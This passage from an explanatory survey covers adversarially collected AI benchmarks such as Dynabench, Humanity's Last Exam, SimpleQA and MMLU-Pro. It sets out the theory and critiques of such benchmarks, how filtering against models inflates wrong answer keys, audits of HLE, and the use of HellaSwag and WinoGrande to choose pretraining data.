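| Trained on round 2 only | 80.7 | 76.5 | 77.4 | 74.9 |

Training on the first round raised the score on the round 2 test by almost 12 points but did not improve scores on the round 3 and 4 tests. Training on the second round then raised the scores on those two tests by about 14 points, while training on the third changed little. A model trained on the second round's roughly 8,000 entries did about as well on the last two tests as the final adversary, which was trained on almost half a million older entries and two more rounds of new data. The second round was the first with altered entries and a list of weaknesses, so these may have mattered more than the live model.

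Vidgen and colleagues tested the adversaries on HateCheck, an outside set of 3,728 short examples covering 29 kinds of hateful and harmless statements. Accuracy rose from 60% for the first adversary to 95% for the fourth. Perspective, a widely used commercial classifier, scored 77% overall but 48% on the harmless examples, where the fourth adversary scored 93%.

This is a large gain on a test that other researchers wrote, but Vidgen and colleagues warn that the test may not be fully independent of their data. The weaknesses they listed for their writers overlap with those that HateCheck tests, and 21 entries match HateCheck examples apart from capitals and punctuation. HateCheck can show only that a model lacks certain weaknesses, not that it works well in general. Neither HateCheck nor the project's own test sets consist of real posts, so the results don't establish how well the final model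 would moderate a website. The project also had no group that wrote without an adversary, so some of the gain may come simply from having 41,255 carefully labelled entries.

### Testing new models on an old model's mistakes

Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, agreed that the popular tests were saturated and flawed but rejected Dynabench's solution. Bowman had helped create SNLI and MNLI. Their main objection was that adversarial collection can make a test less valid. A reading comprehension test should cover all the skills that reading its kind of text requires, but adversarial collection tends to leave out whatever the adversary already does well. For example, if the adversary handles simple negation, few examples of it will get into the test, and a later model could lose that ability without its score falling.

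They also argue that such a test rewards models for being different from the adversary, even if they are no better. Suppose an adversary gets 100 out of 1,000 ordinary questions wrong, and those 100 become the test. A second model also gets 100 of the 1,000 wrong, but only 20 of them are the same, so it scores 80% on the test. A third model gets only 50 wrong, all of which the adversary also got wrong, so it scores 50%. The third model scores 30 points lower than the second on the test, even though it makes half as many mistakes on the ordinary questions.

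Earlier experiments support both concerns. When Kaushik and colleagues kept only the questions that had fooled BERT, about half of the remaining "when" questions disappeared. Phang and colleagues found that models related to the adversary usually fell several places in the rankings.

Bowman and Dahl would rather have ordinary tests with better labels, fewer artifacts, and either harder examples or far more of them. Such tests would be expensive. They estimate that detecting an improvement from 98% to 98.1% takes about a hundred times as many examples as detecting one from 80% to 81%, and that 500,000 NLI examples with ten labels each would cost over $1 million. They also think occasional competitions could be useful for comparing how hard it is to fool each of several systems. Bartolo and colleagues' live trial was similar, with workers trying to fool one of four question-answering models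 without knowing which.

Kiela and colleagues published their paper in the same month. They don't mention Bowman and Dahl, but they respond to similar objections. They accept that adversarial collection can produce unnatural data and that writers may focus too much on one model's weaknesses. To address these problems, they propose using several different models as adversaries and testing new models on every earlier round and on good ordinary datasets. They also argue that worst-case performance matters more than average performance for a system that will deal with people in critical settings.

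Keeping ordinary tests alongside the adversarial ones, as Dynaboard's leaderboards did, largely solves the problem of lost coverage. But the ordinary tests then provide the coverage that the adversarial ones lack, which is close to what Bowman and Dahl wanted. Using several models as adversaries makes it harder for a model to score well just by making unusual mistakes, though any model outside the group still has an advantage. The live error rate avoids this advantage because people attack each model separately, but it requires new human work for every model.

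### How much repeated rounds can guarantee

Kiela and colleagues expected that, with enough rounds, writers would expose and eliminate any bias in the models. Shirali, Abebe and Hardt (2022), in *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks*, studied mathematically whether repeated rounds must keep improving models. Their main model of the process makes five assumptions:

- Some classifier in the class that developers search gets every case right.
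- Developers can always find a model whose error rate on the current training data is at most ε, but they may not be able to do better.
- Writers find all the mistakes of the current model, in their true proportions.
- The next model trains on an equal mixture of the original data and the mistakes of each earlier model.
- The final answer is a majority vote of all the models.

These assumptions are mostly generous, since real writers find only some of a model's mistakes. Whether the process can get well below ε matters because the last few errors may include the most important cases.

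It can, at first. Imagine ten million cases, an ε of 1%, and original data that represent all the cases fairly:

1. Model A trains on the original data and gets at most 100,000 cases wrong.
2. Model B trains on a mixture that is half original data and half A's mistakes. Its 1% error could all fall in one half, so it may get up to 2% of either half wrong. It therefore repeats at most 2,000 of A's mistakes, and makes at most 200,000 mistakes in total.
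3. Model C trains on three equal parts and may get up to 3% of any part wrong. It repeats at most 3,000 of A's mistakes and 6,000 of B's.
4. The majority vote is wrong only where at least two models are wrong, which is at most 2,000 + 3,000 + 6,000 = 11,000 cases.

Three rounds of training thus reduce the guaranteed error from 1% to 0.11%, or from ε to 11ε² in general. This guarantee is useful only when ε is small. At an ε of 10%, it allows an error of 11%, which is worse than the first model alone.

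Progress can then stall. Suppose every model gets the same 125 cases wrong, plus 24,875 others that change each time. The 125 make up only 0.5% of each model's mistakes, so the next model can miss them all and still stay within its 1% limit. After 200 rounds, the training data contain so many sets of old mistakes that at least one set has a weight of 0.5% or less, and a new model can repeat that whole set. The majority vote never corrects the 125 cases. More generally, Shirali and colleagues prove that on some tasks an error of at least ε²/8 can remain forever.

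This is a worst case, and 125 is much less than 11,000, so later rounds may still help. The result rules out a general guarantee that more rounds will eventually eliminate the errors, so it is compatible with the study by Wallace and colleagues, whose model kept improving over twenty rounds. Their study also used a different measure, the accuracy of a single model trained on all the examples so far.

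To test whether stalling happens in practice, Shirali and colleagues simulated the process with small neural networks on SNLI and on CIFAR-10, a set of small images. They kept only examples that a first model had classified correctly, so a perfect solution existed, but the error still levelled off above zero. Runs whose mistakes overlapped in the way the theory describes tended to end with more errors. The networks had at most 120,000 parameters and no pretraining apart from ready-made word vectors for SNLI, so the simulations are weak evidence about modern language models.

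Wrong or arbitrary labels make the problem worse. Suppose 5% of the ten million cases have random labels. Any model will get about half of these wrong, or 250,000, plus up to 100,000 others. At least 71% of the mistakes are then randomly labelled cases, and if the mistakes make up half of the next training set, at least 38% of that set is randomly labelled. Human checks reduce the number of bad labels but may not eliminate them. In the hate-speech project, agreement among the people checking the unaltered entries fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.52 in the fourth, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Vidgen and colleagues point to a growing share of subtle hostility, which people often disagree about.

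Shirali and colleagues also analyze a hierarchical design that repeats the three-round process three times. The majority vote from each repetition serves as a single model, whose mistakes feed into the next repetition. The final answer is the majority vote of these three models. This design guarantees an error of at most 543ε³, or 5,430 of the ten million cases, about half as many as before. In the worst case, an error of ε³/2, or five cases, still remains.

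This design needs nine rounds of training instead of three, and the rounds have to run one after another, because separate teams working in parallel might find the same weaknesses. Its guarantee is better only if the model is already accurate. When ε is above about 2%, 543ε³ is larger than 11ε², so the simple design has the stronger guarantee.

### The move to MLCommons

Facebook later stopped hosting Dynabench, and MLCommons, the industry consortium behind the MLPerf tests of computer hardware, formed a working group to develop it. By then, the platform had more than 1,800 registered users. Facebook Research's *dynabench* code page now directs visitors to MLCommons.

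MLCommons planned to use Dynabench for DataPerf, a set of competitions on data quality. In one of these, participants upload training data instead of a model, and the platform trains models on the data and scores them. After the first five DataPerf challenges, MLCommons merged the two projects into a working group on data-centric machine learning, with Bartolo as one of its three chairs. The group announced collaborations with Common Crawl, which collects web text, and with NASA, among others. Adversarial collection remained part of the group's work, but by then the platform also hosted data competitions more generally.

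Kiela and colleagues had foreseen several obstacles to making such a test the standard. They thought the main one would be comparing scores when the test keeps changing, although they noted that translation researchers already accept new test data every year. Another was the expense, since an ANLI example cost about $1.00 to write and check, compared with $0.50 for SNLI and $0.64 for MNLI. They hoped adversarial tests would last long enough to justify it.

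They also acknowledged that the method suited tasks with a short, definite answer. Whether somebody has fooled a model is much less clear when the model writes a paragraph. This limitation mattered more as general-purpose models replaced classifiers trained for one task and developers mostly stopped reporting NLI scores.

Dynaboard's technical design was probably an obstacle too. It required developers to upload their models, and in 2021 it ran them without graphics processors and measured their memory use against a limit of 16 gigabytes. GPT-3's parameters alone take up about 350 gigabytes at two bytes each. Later test builders could avoid both problems by using leading models only to select questions and then publishing a fixed set, as Humanity's Last Exam did.

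## Exams built from questions that leading models fail

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) is a set of 2,500 academic questions, most of which were answered incorrectly by every leading model tested while experts were writing the exam. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, and Scale AI, a company that supplies training data to AI developers, released it in January 2025. Unlike Dynabench, which needed live models for as long as the test went on, HLE used its adversary models only during writing. The published questions then stayed fixed, so anyone could run a new model on them.

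### From 70,000 attempts to 2,500 questions

The organizers wanted a replacement for tests such as MMLU, on which leading models already scored above 90%. Nearly 1,000 experts from 50 countries contributed, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the *Nature* version of the HLE paper. Most were professors, researchers or people with graduate degrees. They competed for $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author.

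Contributors wrote each question along with its answer and a full solution. Questions had to be original and hard to look up, with one answer that experts would accept. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. About three-quarters of the final questions require an exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice with five or more options. One question asks how many paired tendons are supported by a small bone near a hummingbird's tail.

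Each question then went to the adversary models. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) lists GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, plus o1-mini and o1-preview for questions without images. Every model had to get an exact-answer question wrong. A multiple-choice question could still pass if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. When a model reached the right answer through bad reasoning, the organizers encouraged the contributor to change the question, for instance by adding options. This is adversarial data collection much like ANLI's, but with experts instead of crowdworkers and far larger rewards.

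| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Attempts to defeat the models | more than 70,000 |
| Questions that succeeded and went to reviewers | about 13,000 |
| Candidates after the first round of expert review | 6,000 |
| Public questions after the second round | 2,700 |
| Public questions in the final exam | 2,500 |

In the first round, one to three reviewers with graduate degrees in the subject helped the contributor improve each question. In the second, organizers and expert reviewers chose among the good questions. Scale AI attributes the final reduction in the number of questions to outside feedback and the removal of questions whose answers were easy to find online. The organizers also kept a private set of questions to detect models fitted to the public ones.

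### Three other exams

OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) has 4,326 short factual questions. The question writers looked at four model answers to each question, mostly from versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question unless at least one answer was wrong. A second person then answered the question independently, and OpenAI kept it only if the two people's answers agreed.

MMLU-Pro (2024) filtered the questions in MMLU by running eight small open models on them and removing 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. It then added harder questions from other sources and increased the number of options from four to as many as ten.

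For BIG-Bench Extra Hard (2025), researchers at Google DeepMind replaced each of the 23 reasoning tasks in an older test with a harder task of the same kind. They kept revising a task until two of the company's models both scored below 70% on it.

| Exam | Adversary models | What the builders discarded |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | Mostly versions of GPT-4 | Questions with no wrong answer among four |
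| MMLU-Pro | Eight open models with 6 to 13 billion parameters | Questions that at least five models got right |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Four to six models from three companies | Exact-answer questions that any model got right, and multiple-choice questions that two or more got right |
| BIG-Bench Extra Hard | Gemini 1.5 Flash and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | Versions of a whole task that were too easy for either model |

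Some of these rules are much stricter than others. A SimpleQA question could stay even if three of the four answers were right, while for most HLE questions one correct answer was enough for elimination. HLE's rule produces a harder exam, but it also favors faulty questions much more strongly.

### How wrong answers get through the filter

Suppose contributors submit 1,000 questions and 5% of them have a wrong answer key. The adversary model can solve 80% of the sound questions.

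1. Of the 950 sound questions, the model solves 760, and the builders discard them. That leaves 190.
2. On the 50 faulty questions, the model's answer almost never matches the wrong key, whether or not the model knows the subject. All 50 appear to have defeated it.
3. The exam now has 240 questions, and 50 of them, or 21%, are faulty.

If the model happened to give the keyed answer to one faulty question in ten, 45 faulty questions would remain and would still make up 19% of the filtered set. In general, if filtering removes no faulty questions, their share afterwards is e ÷ (e + (1 − e)(1 − s)), where e is their share before filtering and s is the share of sound questions that the model solves.

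| Sound questions the model solves | Faulty share after filtering, starting from 5% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5% |
| 50% | 10% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 34% |
| 95% | 51% |

This problem gets worse as the adversary improves. Adding adversaries has a similar effect, because a sound question is then kept only if every one of them fails it. That is awkward for test builders, since Phang and colleagues had recommended using several adversaries to make filtered tests fairer to the models used to build them.

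In HLE, about 13,000 of 70,000 attempts passed the model filter. If every faulty question passed, filtering multiplied the share of faulty questions by 5.4, so a 3% error rate in contributors' questions would have become 16% in the pool sent to reviewers. This estimate is rough because the 70,000 attempts probably include repeated tries at the same question. It also doesn't account for the faulty questions that reviewers caught.

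Test builders can use the same effect to find mistakes. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning, tested language models on existing statistics exams and flagged every multiple-choice question that at most one model got right. A manual check of those questions found two wrong answer keys among 73 multiple-choice questions. Human checking is therefore most useful after the filter, when there are fewer questions to read and a larger share of them are faulty. In the example above, a careful check of the 240 remaining questions would find all 50 faulty ones with about a quarter of the work of checking the original 1,000.

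The checking has to be thorough. HLE's reviewers did not have to verify a solution in full if that would take more than five minutes, which is very little time for a question meant to defeat specialists' intuitions and the best models. SimpleQA's second answerers had an easier job because its questions ask for single facts, such as a date or a name. OpenAI had a third person answer 1,000 of them and estimated from the disagreements that about 3% of the exam was faulty. BIG-Bench Extra Hard's builders selected whole tasks by their average scores, so a wrong answer key did not give an individual question a better chance of being included.

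### Auditing Humanity's Last Exam

In July 2025, FutureHouse, a laboratory that builds AI agents for scientific research, released the first large outside audit of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). The audit combined AI-backed analysis with human review, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. For about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions without images, FutureHouse found published evidence that directly conflicted with the official answer or its explanation. It also released HLE Bio/Chem Gold, a smaller set of questions that had passed its checks.

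One of FutureHouse's examples asks which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a percentage of all terrestrial matter. The official answer is oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which lasted about a millisecond, and chemists expect that the element would be a solid rather than a gas. Radon is a more sensible answer, but a model that gives it fails the question, and the contributor needed models to fail. FutureHouse blamed questions like this on the incentives, and the prize rules do seem to have rewarded trick questions as well as difficult ones.

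Phan and colleagues responded in a revised version of their paper. Their own audits had found that experts disagreed with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions. The figure was 18% for a set of biology, chemistry and health questions chosen to examine FutureHouse's criticism. It rose to 25% if one dissenting expert was enough to count a question as disputed, which is closer to FutureHouse's method. Much of the gap between 18% and FutureHouse's 29% is therefore due to how many experts have to disagree. The organizers also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam that they would keep correcting.

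Neither disagreement among experts nor conflicting evidence in the literature proves that an answer in the key is wrong. But even the lowest of these estimates matters for an exam on which a strong model fails about half of the questions. If a model scores 54% and 15% of the answers in the key are wrong, up to a third of the model's apparent mistakes could be errors in the key.

The most extensive audit, *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026), covers the whole exam. Outside experts judged each question, its answer and its solution. The researchers also compared the official answer with eight attempts from each of several models, and their own experts made the final decision. Only 668 questions passed unchanged. Two teams of experts independently proposed repairs for the others where possible, and 1,143 more passed after revision. The remaining 689 are uncertain, often because checking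 them would require knowledge that the reviewers lacked or assumptions that the question doesn't state.

These numbers do not mean that 73% of HLE is wrong. Many of the revisions changed only the written solution, which is not used in scoring. The uncertain questions are concentrated in subjects such as engineering and the humanities, where the reviewers could rarely confirm or refute an answer.

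One of the repaired questions is about speculative decoding, a way of speeding up a language model. A small draft model proposes each token, and the main model accepts it with probability min(1, P_main ÷ P_draft), where P_main and P_draft are the probabilities the two models assign to the token. The question asks for the expected acceptance rate when the same model plays both roles. The ratio is then always 1, so the acceptance rate is exactly 1. The official answer was "less than 1," because rounding can differ slightly between calculations on a graphics processor. A model that applied the formula would have been marked wrong. In another case, the official answer named the wrong part of the brainstem as the site of the damage causing a complete paralysis of one of the eye nerves.

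Zhai and colleagues also tested models on questions without images, before and after the repairs. The "revised questions" in the table are those where they changed the question or the answer. The last column is estimated from the other scores.

| Model | Whole exam, original | Whole exam, repaired | Revised questions, original | Revised questions, repaired | All other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
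| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% | about 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% | about 46% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% | about 40% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% | about 36% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% | about 24% |

Each of these models gained about 26% as much on the whole exam as on the revised questions. If scores on the other questions stayed the same, revised questions make up about a quarter of the exam without images. That share is close to the higher estimates from the earlier audits, but it includes questions revised for problems with notation and wording as well as for wrong answers.

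All five models scored higher on the revised questions than on the rest of the exam, by up to 19 points. This is expected from how HLE selected its questions. A question got in only if the screening models failed it, and they could fail even an easy question if its answer key was wrong. Some of these questions turned out to be of ordinary difficulty once their keys were corrected.

Two other explanations are possible. The repairers saw models' answers, and if they favored answers that models agreed on, scores on the repaired questions would be too high. The other questions still include uncertain ones, and some of these may have wrong answer keys that lower scores. Zhai and colleagues left the final decisions to experts and did not treat agreement among models as proof, but their results can't separate these effects from the selection effect.

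All five models stayed in the same order after the repairs, although the gap between GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro shrank from 7 points to 5. HLE's errors have distorted how far models appear to be from expert knowledge more than how they rank against each other.

### Were the adversaries at a disadvantage?

If HLE's adversaries suffered the same ranking penalty as those in AFLite-filtered tests, the exam would favour companies whose models the organizers had not used. The scores at release give little sign of one:

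| Model | Role in building HLE | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Adversary | 2.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Adversary | 4.1% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Adversary | 4.6% |
| o1 | Adversary | 8.0% |
| DeepSeek R1 (questions without images) | None | 8.5% |

The best comparison is between o1 and DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model that came out in the same month as the exam. R1 scored half a point higher, but the margin of error for each score is more than a point. In its developers' tests, R1 had been slightly behind o1 on MMLU and on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The exam may therefore penalize o1 slightly, but the effect is much smaller than the one Phang and colleagues measured. Grok 2, another model that the organizers had not used, scored within a point of GPT-4o.

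The most likely reason is that models from three companies had all failed most of the same questions. The remaining questions were hard for that whole generation of models, including those not used as adversaries. The penalty did not carry over to later models from the same companies either. In the organizers' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 21.6% and GPT-5 scored 25.3%, although earlier models from both companies had been used as adversaries.

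The rules should have held the adversary models' scores near zero, but these models could still get some questions right. Their answers vary between attempts, so they sometimes solved questions they had failed before, and some of their correct multiple-choice answers were guesses. The organizers chose to keep these questions. They warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress and that low scores are partly a product of how they built the exam. GPT-4o's score of 3% is therefore not an estimate of the share of expert-level questions it could answer, because contributors had already thrown out the ones it answered correctly.

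SimpleQA gives mixed evidence on whether a test penalizes the models used as adversaries. The question writers used OpenAI's models, yet GPT-4o answered 38% of the questions correctly and Claude 3.5 Sonnet only 29%. But Claude declined to answer about a third of the questions, and GPT-4o almost none. Of the questions they attempted, Claude got 44% right and GPT-4o 39%. That gap could reflect a penalty for GPT-4o, or Claude may just have answered only when it was more likely to be right. On BIG-Bench Extra Hard, the best general-purpose model at release was Gemini 2.0 Flash, which is closely related to both adversaries, so any penalty was too small to keep it from ranking first. MMLU-Pro's adversaries were all much weaker than the leading models, which probably made the test fairer to those models but also easier for them.

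### How long the exams stayed hard

Scores on HLE rose quickly, although its name suggested that it would be the last exam of its kind. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI's deep research, an agent that can spend up to half an hour on a task, reached 26.6% within weeks of the exam's release. The later scores below come from There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*, a page that tracks published results.

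| Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | o1 | 8.0% |
| February 2025 | OpenAI deep research | 26.6% |
| July 2025 | Grok 4 Heavy | 44.4% |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4% |
| 16 April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 46.9% |
| 20 April 2026 | Kimi K2.6 | 54.0% |

These scores are not all comparable, because some systems could search the web and others could not. Deep research, with web access, scored higher in February 2025 than GPT-5 did without it in the organizers' tests. The organizers had tried to remove questions that a simple search could answer, but HLE's contributors did not write their questions against agents that read many pages and combine what they find.

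The jump from 8% to 26.6% also exaggerates the speed of progress, because the filter had held the first scores down. The billion-hour forecast for HellaSwag went wrong for a similar reason. After the first half year, progress on HLE looks slower, at about 10 points between July 2025 and April 2026. Errors in the answer key will make the highest scores hard to interpret. If 15% of the official answers are wrong, a model that knew every correct answer would score only about 85%, and a higher score would be a reason to suspect that the model had seen the official answers.

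By late 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis listed HLE and MMLU-Pro as legacy tests in *Intelligence Benchmarking*, its description of its methods. The firm's main index now includes HLE-Diamond, a selection of 1,000 HLE questions, half on reasoning and half on knowledge, all with open answers. At least these HLE questions evidently still have some use for comparing the newest models.

MMLU-Pro was never as hard for leading models. GPT-4o scored 72.6% when the exam came out in mid-2024, and DeepSeek R1 reached 84% in January 2025. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 scored 62.5% without web search in February 2025, four months after the exam's release. BIG-Bench Extra Hard was much less difficult from the start for models that reason at length before answering. OpenAI's o3-mini, which does this, scored 44.8%, while Gemini 2.0 Flash, which does not, scored 9.8%. Both scores are harmonic means,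 which give extra weight to the tasks a model does worst on.

In November 2026, Google DeepMind released an exam that tests leading models on questions almost anyone can answer. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, collected 544 simple prompts, such as a request to count the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. They started with seed prompts that were easy to solve, easy to explain and surprising for a leading model to get wrong, then built each one into a family of four related prompts. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, reports that the launch came with a public contest offering $50,000 in prizes for finding tasks that leading models still fail.

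The top five models got 96% to 98% of the prompts right on a single attempt. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and related prompts, their average fell to 85.8%. HLE's filter would have removed nearly all of these prompts, because it discarded most questions as soon as one model answered them correctly once. The filter could therefore select questions beyond a model's knowledge, but not easy ones that a model gets wrong only some of the time. Almost three-quarters of the wrong answers on the new exam came from prompts that test visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than it did with text.

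## Adversarially built benchmarks as guides in pretraining

HellaSwag stopped separating the leading models in 2023, but it is still hard for small models, and developers have kept using it on those. Before an expensive pretraining run, they train small models on several versions of the data, score each model on a set of tests, and train the large model on the version whose model scores best. These tests regularly include HellaSwag and WinoGrande.

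### Choosing the text for FineWeb

FineWeb is a public dataset of 15 trillion tokens from Common Crawl's web archive. In *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) describe how, at each step of building it, they trained two models of 1.7 billion parameters on each version of the data, keeping everything else the same, and averaged their scores. They looked for tests whose scores varied little between random samples of the same data, rose steadily during training, and were above chance for models of this size. Eight tests qualified, including HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The criteria did not include whether a test had been filtered against a model.

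Penedo and colleagues ran one of these comparisons after a disappointing HellaSwag score. Models trained on their data now performed as well as those trained on RefinedWeb, a rival web dataset, but models trained on C4, a much older and smaller one, still did better on some tests, HellaSwag in particular. C4's makers had cleaned their text with a few simple rules. Penedo and colleagues applied those rules to the crawl that C4 came from, trained models on about 28 billion tokens of each resulting dataset, and compared the models' HellaSwag scores.

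| Rules applied | Tokens removed | Effect on HellaSwag |
|---|---|---|
| Drop pages with a curly bracket | 2.8% | Small gain |
| Word-length rule | 4.3% | Small gain |
| Drop lines without final punctuation | About 30% | Largest gain from a single rule |
| All except the punctuation rule | About 7% | Larger gain than the punctuation rule alone |
| All | At least 30% | Matches C4 |

They chose the fourth option because the punctuation rule threw away too much text, even though applying every rule would have matched C4. They later found a milder substitute, which drops a page if no more than 12% of its lines end in punctuation. Together with two other new rules, it removed about 22% of the tokens, raised the average score over all the tests by about 1%, and made the dataset outperform C4. The researchers had used HellaSwag to find the problem and rank the candidates, but they also weighed the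 loss of text, and they picked the final rules by the average score.

In at least one case, researchers discovered a mistake from the scores and confirmed it by reading the pages. They had assumed that removing duplicates across the whole archive would help. In a crawl from 2013, this left only a tenth of the text, and a model trained on that tenth did worse than one trained on text from the discarded part. The pages they had kept contained more advertising and more incoherent lists of keywords than the pages they had discarded.

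HellaSwag scores also limited how strictly the researchers filtered FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb made up of educational pages. A classifier rated each page from 0 to 5, and the researchers kept pages rated 3 or higher as the best compromise between tests of knowledge and tests like HellaSwag. Training on the subset instead of FineWeb raised scores on MMLU from 33% to 37% and on ARC, a set of school science questions, from 46% to 57%.

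### DataComp-LM

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024), in *DataComp-LM*, turned this kind of comparison into an open competition. Participants select training data from a pool of up to 240 trillion tokens, and a fixed recipe trains a model on their selection. The main score for small models, called CORE, averages 22 tests that give steady results even at small scale. HellaSwag counts twice, once with no solved examples in the prompt and once with ten, and WinoGrande counts once. Each accuracy is first rescaled so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect result scores 1:

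centered accuracy = (accuracy − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

An accuracy of 55% is therefore worth 0.40 on HellaSwag, where chance is 25%, but only 0.10 on WinoGrande, where chance is 50%.

Li and colleagues used models of 1.4 billion parameters to compare ways of picking the best pages. Simple cleaning rules alone gave a CORE score of 27.5. Keeping the pages that other sites link to most lowered it to 26.1, and asking a language model whether each page was helpful raised it to 28.6. The highest score, 30.2, came from a small word-based classifier trained to recognize text resembling answers to instructions and popular explanations on Reddit. Li and colleagues used this classifier to build the dataset DCLM-Baseline.

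The choice held up on a larger model and a different test. A model with 7 billion parameters scored 50.8% on MMLU after training on 276 billion tokens of DCLM-Baseline, compared with 37.3% for FineWeb-Edu. MMLU isn't part of CORE, and models with about a billion parameters score no better than chance on it in this setup, so the small-model comparison could not have selected for it directly. But Li and colleagues saw MMLU scores when they tuned the classifier's settings on larger models, which makes the check less independent. Leaked HellaSwag questions don't seem to explain the results. When they removed matching text from the training data, the HellaSwag score rose from 77.9% to 78.4%.

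This is good evidence that choosing data by a broad set of tests can produce a more capable model. It doesn't show how much HellaSwag or WinoGrande contributed, since they make up only three of CORE's 22 entries. Researchers still use both tests this way. *Joint Selection for Large-Scale Pre-Training Data via Policy Gradient-based Mask Learning* (2025), for example, evaluates selections from FineWeb on twelve tasks, including these two.

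### Which tests predict the larger model

The approach assumes that the data that are best for a small model are also best for a large one. *DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) checked this by training models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on each of 25 datasets. Decision accuracy is the share of the 300 pairs of datasets in which the dataset that won on a small model also won at 1 billion parameters. When datasets were compared by their average score on ten tests, models with 150 million parameters gave a decision accuracy of about 80%, whereas guessing would give 50%.

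Small models needed far more compute to give useful results on HellaSwag than on MMLU or ARC. Results on HellaSwag, WinoGrande and Social IQA gave little information until the small models passed some threshold of compute, after which predictions improved steadily. Magnusson and colleagues made predictions possible with less compute by measuring the probability a small model gave to the right answer instead of its accuracy. With this score, 0.01% of the large model's compute was enough to predict more than 80% of the HellaSwag winners.

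Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025), in *Signal and Noise*, used the same models to investigate why some tests make better guides. They defined two quantities for each test:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) ÷ average score, across models trained on different data

noise = standard deviation ÷ average score, across the last few saved versions of one model

On a test with a high signal-to-noise ratio, scores differ more between models trained on different datasets than one model's score varies during training. This ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy between tests, while neither signal nor noise alone predicted it well.

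The table shows how well models with 150 million parameters predict the 1-billion-parameter ranking. "Likelihood" means that the researchers ranked models by the probability each assigned to the right answer, per byte of text, instead of by how often each chose it. ARC's Challenge part contains only questions that two simple programs both got wrong.

| Test | Filtered against a model or program | Signal-to-noise ratio, accuracy | Decision accuracy, accuracy | Decision accuracy, likelihood |
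|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | Yes | 11.8 | 74.3% | 95.3% |
| PIQA | Yes | 4.2 | 73.3% | 72.7% |
| Social IQA | Yes | 5.5 | 55.0% | 80.0% |
| WinoGrande | Yes | 4.6 | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| ARC Challenge | Yes | 6.6 | 83.3% | 95.0% |
| ARC Easy | No | 21.0 | 93.0% | 93.0% |
| MMLU | No | 9.8 | 89.0% | 92.0% |

A developer who chose between two datasets by the WinoGrande accuracy of such small models would have done about as well choosing at random, probably because small models barely beat chance on that benchmark. *IMU-1* (2026) describes a small model whose HellaSwag accuracy rose from 39.3% to 51.1% between an early saved version and the final one, while its WinoGrande accuracy rose only from 52.3% to 55.2%. The WinoGrande development set has 1,267 questions, so the sampling error of a score near 50% is about 1.4 points, and the difference between two good datasets can easily be smaller.

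HellaSwag is also a more reliable guide than WinoGrande to how models perform after pretraining. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models' scores before and after supervised fine-tuning, a form of post-training on example answers. For HellaSwag, the correlation was 0.99 for models with 240 million parameters and for those with a billion. For WinoGrande, it was −0.31 for the smaller models and 0.32 for the larger ones.

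### Is the adversarial filtering what makes HellaSwag useful?

Adversarial filtering isn't enough to make a benchmark a good guide, since HellaSwag and WinoGrande both used it. ARC is the closest thing to a controlled comparison, because its two parts come from the same collection of questions. ARC Easy was the better guide by almost ten points when measured by accuracy, but ARC Challenge was ahead by two when measured by likelihood. The two parts also differ in difficulty and size, but these results show no consistent benefit from filtering.

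The way the researchers scored HellaSwag made much more difference, raising its decision accuracy from 74.3% to 95.3%. This score depends only on the right ending. HellaSwag's filter changed only the wrong endings, so the scoring that makes the test most useful ignores everything the filter did. It treats HellaSwag as a sample of captions and how-to articles that people wrote, and measures how well a model predicts them. Heineman and colleagues did not test adversarial construction themselves, but this is hard to square with the idea that it explains HellaSwag's value as a guide. (For WinoGrande the filter still matters under likelihood scoring, because it determined which questions remained.)

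The 95.3% figure comes from ranking both the small and the large models by the same likelihood score, so it shows only that likelihoods at one size predict likelihoods at another. Magnusson and colleagues' figure of more than 80% is better evidence that likelihoods predict accuracy, because they kept accuracy as the target.

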